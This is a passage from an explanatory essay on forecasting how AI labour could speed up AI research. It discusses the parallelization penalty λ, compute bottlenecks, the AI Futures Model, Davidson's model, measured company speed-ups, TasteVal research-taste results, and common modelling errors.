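| 900 times | 30 times | 4.4 times | 5.5 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 13 times | 32 times |
| 1 trillion times | 1 million times | 43 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 87 times | Unlimited |

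The shortage of compute reduces the gain from extra labour long before that gain nears its maximum. With a million times as much labour, the gain is less than half of what Forethought's equation would give, although it takes a trillion times as much to reach half of the maximum gain.

The limit is very sensitive to w. It falls to 10 if w is 0.7 and rises to about 2,400 if w is 0.3. The forecasters who built the model also give a wide 90% range, from 2 to 201, for how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labour.

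A compute bottleneck also makes the choice of λ less important, because extra labour adds little when compute is scarce, even if the copies coordinate perfectly. If Forethought's 30 fast copies per researcher worked under this equation, with w at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, research would go 8.7 times as fast instead of 15. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 would increase the speedup from 5.6 to 12.7, a factor of 2.3 instead of 4.

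### How the AI Futures Model treats speed

The main equations of the AI Futures Model have no separate term for how fast each agent thinks. If agents become faster and do more coding per chip, the model counts the gain as extra coding labour, and the exponent of 0.5 reduces it just as it would reduce a gain in headcount. If a company replaced its agents with a thirtieth as many, each 30 times as fast, total labour would stay the same, so the model would show no change. But if the penalty applied only to headcount, labour's contribution would rise 5.5-fold.

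This could make the model too pessimistic about companies that choose fewer, faster agents. The size of the error depends on how much of AI's growing coding output comes from speed, which the model doesn't specify. One of its developers has agreed that the model should ideally use different penalties for humans and AI systems.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 update mentions no change to the parallel exponent, λ, but it adds a delay that earlier versions left out, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many software improvements. This delay made very fast progress after automation less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also adjusted his own forecast for sequential steps that the model may have missed. In a quarter of his simulations, getting from fully automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work takes at least six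 months. His adjustment is a sensible way to handle serial depth, because lowering λ would slow every forecast a little without ruling out implausibly fast ones.

### How much the penalty moved dates in an older model

Davidson's 2023 model shows how much λ can change a forecast's dates. With λ at its default of 0.7 and the other parameters at their best-guess settings, the model predicted full automation in about 2040. When a user lowered λ alone to 0.1, the predicted date was five years later. The same change added about two years under the model's aggressive settings, which had predicted full automation in 2027, and three years under another user's preferred settings.

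These delays are small for such an extreme change. A thousandfold increase in research effort contributes 126 times as much with an exponent of 0.7, but only twice as much with an exponent of 0.1. One likely reason the delays are small is that the model also includes rising spending on chips, so AI keeps improving even when additional research achieves little. A forecast that holds compute fixed would leave out this source of improvement.

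These dates are now outdated because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed. Updated versions of the model have given dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The test also changed the exponent λ without refitting the model to past progress, so it probably exaggerates how much the dates should depend on λ.

### The speed-up so far

AI companies are still far from a 15-fold speed-up. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the serial uplift at Anthropic would be 2.83 if every line of the new code were as useful as before. That figure stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how far coding can substitute for other research work. It depends more on how wordy AI-written code is, and falls to about 2 if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing.

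With Greenblatt's suggested exponent of 0.55 for labour, an uplift of 2.83 would make research as a whole 1.77 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa calculates that a doubling would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

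AI could be speeding up a company's research even if the pace of progress stays steady, because progress would slow down without AI's help if improvements are getting harder to find. To measure the speed-up, the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and comparing this year's pace with last year's doesn't provide that estimate.

These observations don't determine λ, because the companies haven't reported what happens to research when only the number of agents changes. The observations do affect how to use the calculated gain, because Forethought's figure of 15 is relative to the pace of 2020–2024, and Kwa's baseline is almost the same period. If research at a company is already 1.77 times as fast as it was then, full automation would make it about 8.6 times as fast as it is now, rather than 15 times.

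The calculation also has to separate the gain from AI labour from the gain from rising compute. Kwa notes that AI companies' compute is tripling every year, which by itself would raise research input about 1.6-fold annually under Greenblatt's assumptions. If compute grew eightfold and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research input would be about five times as high, but AI labour would account for a factor of only two. Attributing the whole increase to AI agents would therefore lead to a large overestimate of λ.

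### Better judgment is a separate gain

Forethought's 30 copies are exactly as capable as the people they replace. If AI systems also become better at choosing experiments, a company can learn more from the same chips. This ability is part of what researchers call research taste, and the parallelization penalty doesn't apply to it because better choices don't require extra workers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run had 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two per task, and used the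 best human attempt as the standard.

They expressed the results as a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the AI system needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results did not improve at a similarly faster rate, so the change in trend reflects models reaching good results sooner more than it reflects better final results.

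The multiplier belongs on the compute term. With a labour share of 0.5, making every hour of experiments 2.3 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, which would raise Forethought's figure of 15 to about 23. Getting the same gain from extra copies would take four times as many of them. In the AI Futures Model, research taste multiplies all experiment throughput, so the gain would be 2.3-fold and compute would not limit it. The choice between these two equations affects the result more than any plausible change in λ.

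The multiplier also has a parallel and a serial version. Each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time, not with half the chips. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. If the speedup from extra chips scales with their number raised to the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65, matching a multiplier of 2.3 would take about 3.6 times as many chips.

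More thinking can partly replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% for a 53% higher total cost, though the confidence interval included zero improvement. The model often predicted an experiment's result and wrote down when it would stop the run early. A separate test suggests that such predictions could save a lot of compute. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models' predictions closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

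The tasks were easier to judge than most AI research, because the system could check its score after each experiment. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be due to chance. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The tasks also supplied the research problem, so they didn't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving.

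Even so, the choice of trend for research taste can change a forecast a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, using the parameter settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators. The chance that better taste alone would keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and carries over to research at a much larger scale.

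### Common errors

Many mistakes in these calculations come from using a reasonable value of λ in the wrong place. The easiest mistake to make is counting the penalty twice. A forecaster might take Forethought's p of 0.3 for λ and multiply it by a labour share of 0.5. The exponent on copies would then be 0.15, and the 30 fast copies per researcher would appear to speed up progress 9-fold instead of 15-fold. Reducing an expert's estimate of the total speed-up by λ also counts the penalty twice if the expert has already allowed for the difficulty of working in parallel.

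Applying λ to speed causes a larger error, because treating 30 fast copies as 900 ordinary ones roughly halves the calculated gain. It would also be a mistake to apply λ to Kwa's serial uplift of 2.5, which already measures how much faster each researcher works. Raising it to the power 0.5 would reduce it to 1.6.

Extrapolating λ far beyond the data overstates the gain. Suppose λ is 0.6 for the first tenfold increase in researchers and 0.3 after that, with a labour share of 0.5. For 30 times as many copies, assuming a constant 0.6 gives a gain of 2.8 instead of 2.4, which is a tolerable error. For 1,000 times as many, it gives 7.9 instead of 4.0. If there is a ceiling like the one Trammell describes in his article for Epoch AI, copies beyond it add nothing and the error keeps growing.

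The last error is harder to notice because it affects a range of forecasts instead of a single result. To show uncertainty, a forecaster may draw λ and β independently from separate ranges. But growth data constrain their ratio much more tightly than either value, as Tadepalli also points out, so many of the pairs drawn this way will be inconsistent with past progress.

The table shows how much this matters. In one column, r stays at 1.2 and β changes with p, while in the other, β stays at 0.25.

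| p | Doubling time after ten doublings, r fixed at 1.2 | Doubling time after ten doublings, β fixed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 16% shorter | Twice as long |
| 0.3 | 29% shorter | 29% shorter |
| 0.6 | 50% shorter | 91% shorter |

With r fixed, progress accelerates in all three cases. With β fixed, changing p also changes r from 0.6 to 2.4, so the same range of penalties produces outcomes from a slowdown to an explosion. Most of that spread comes from values of r the forecaster never meant to consider. Forethought avoids this by drawing r and p first and then setting β to p/r.
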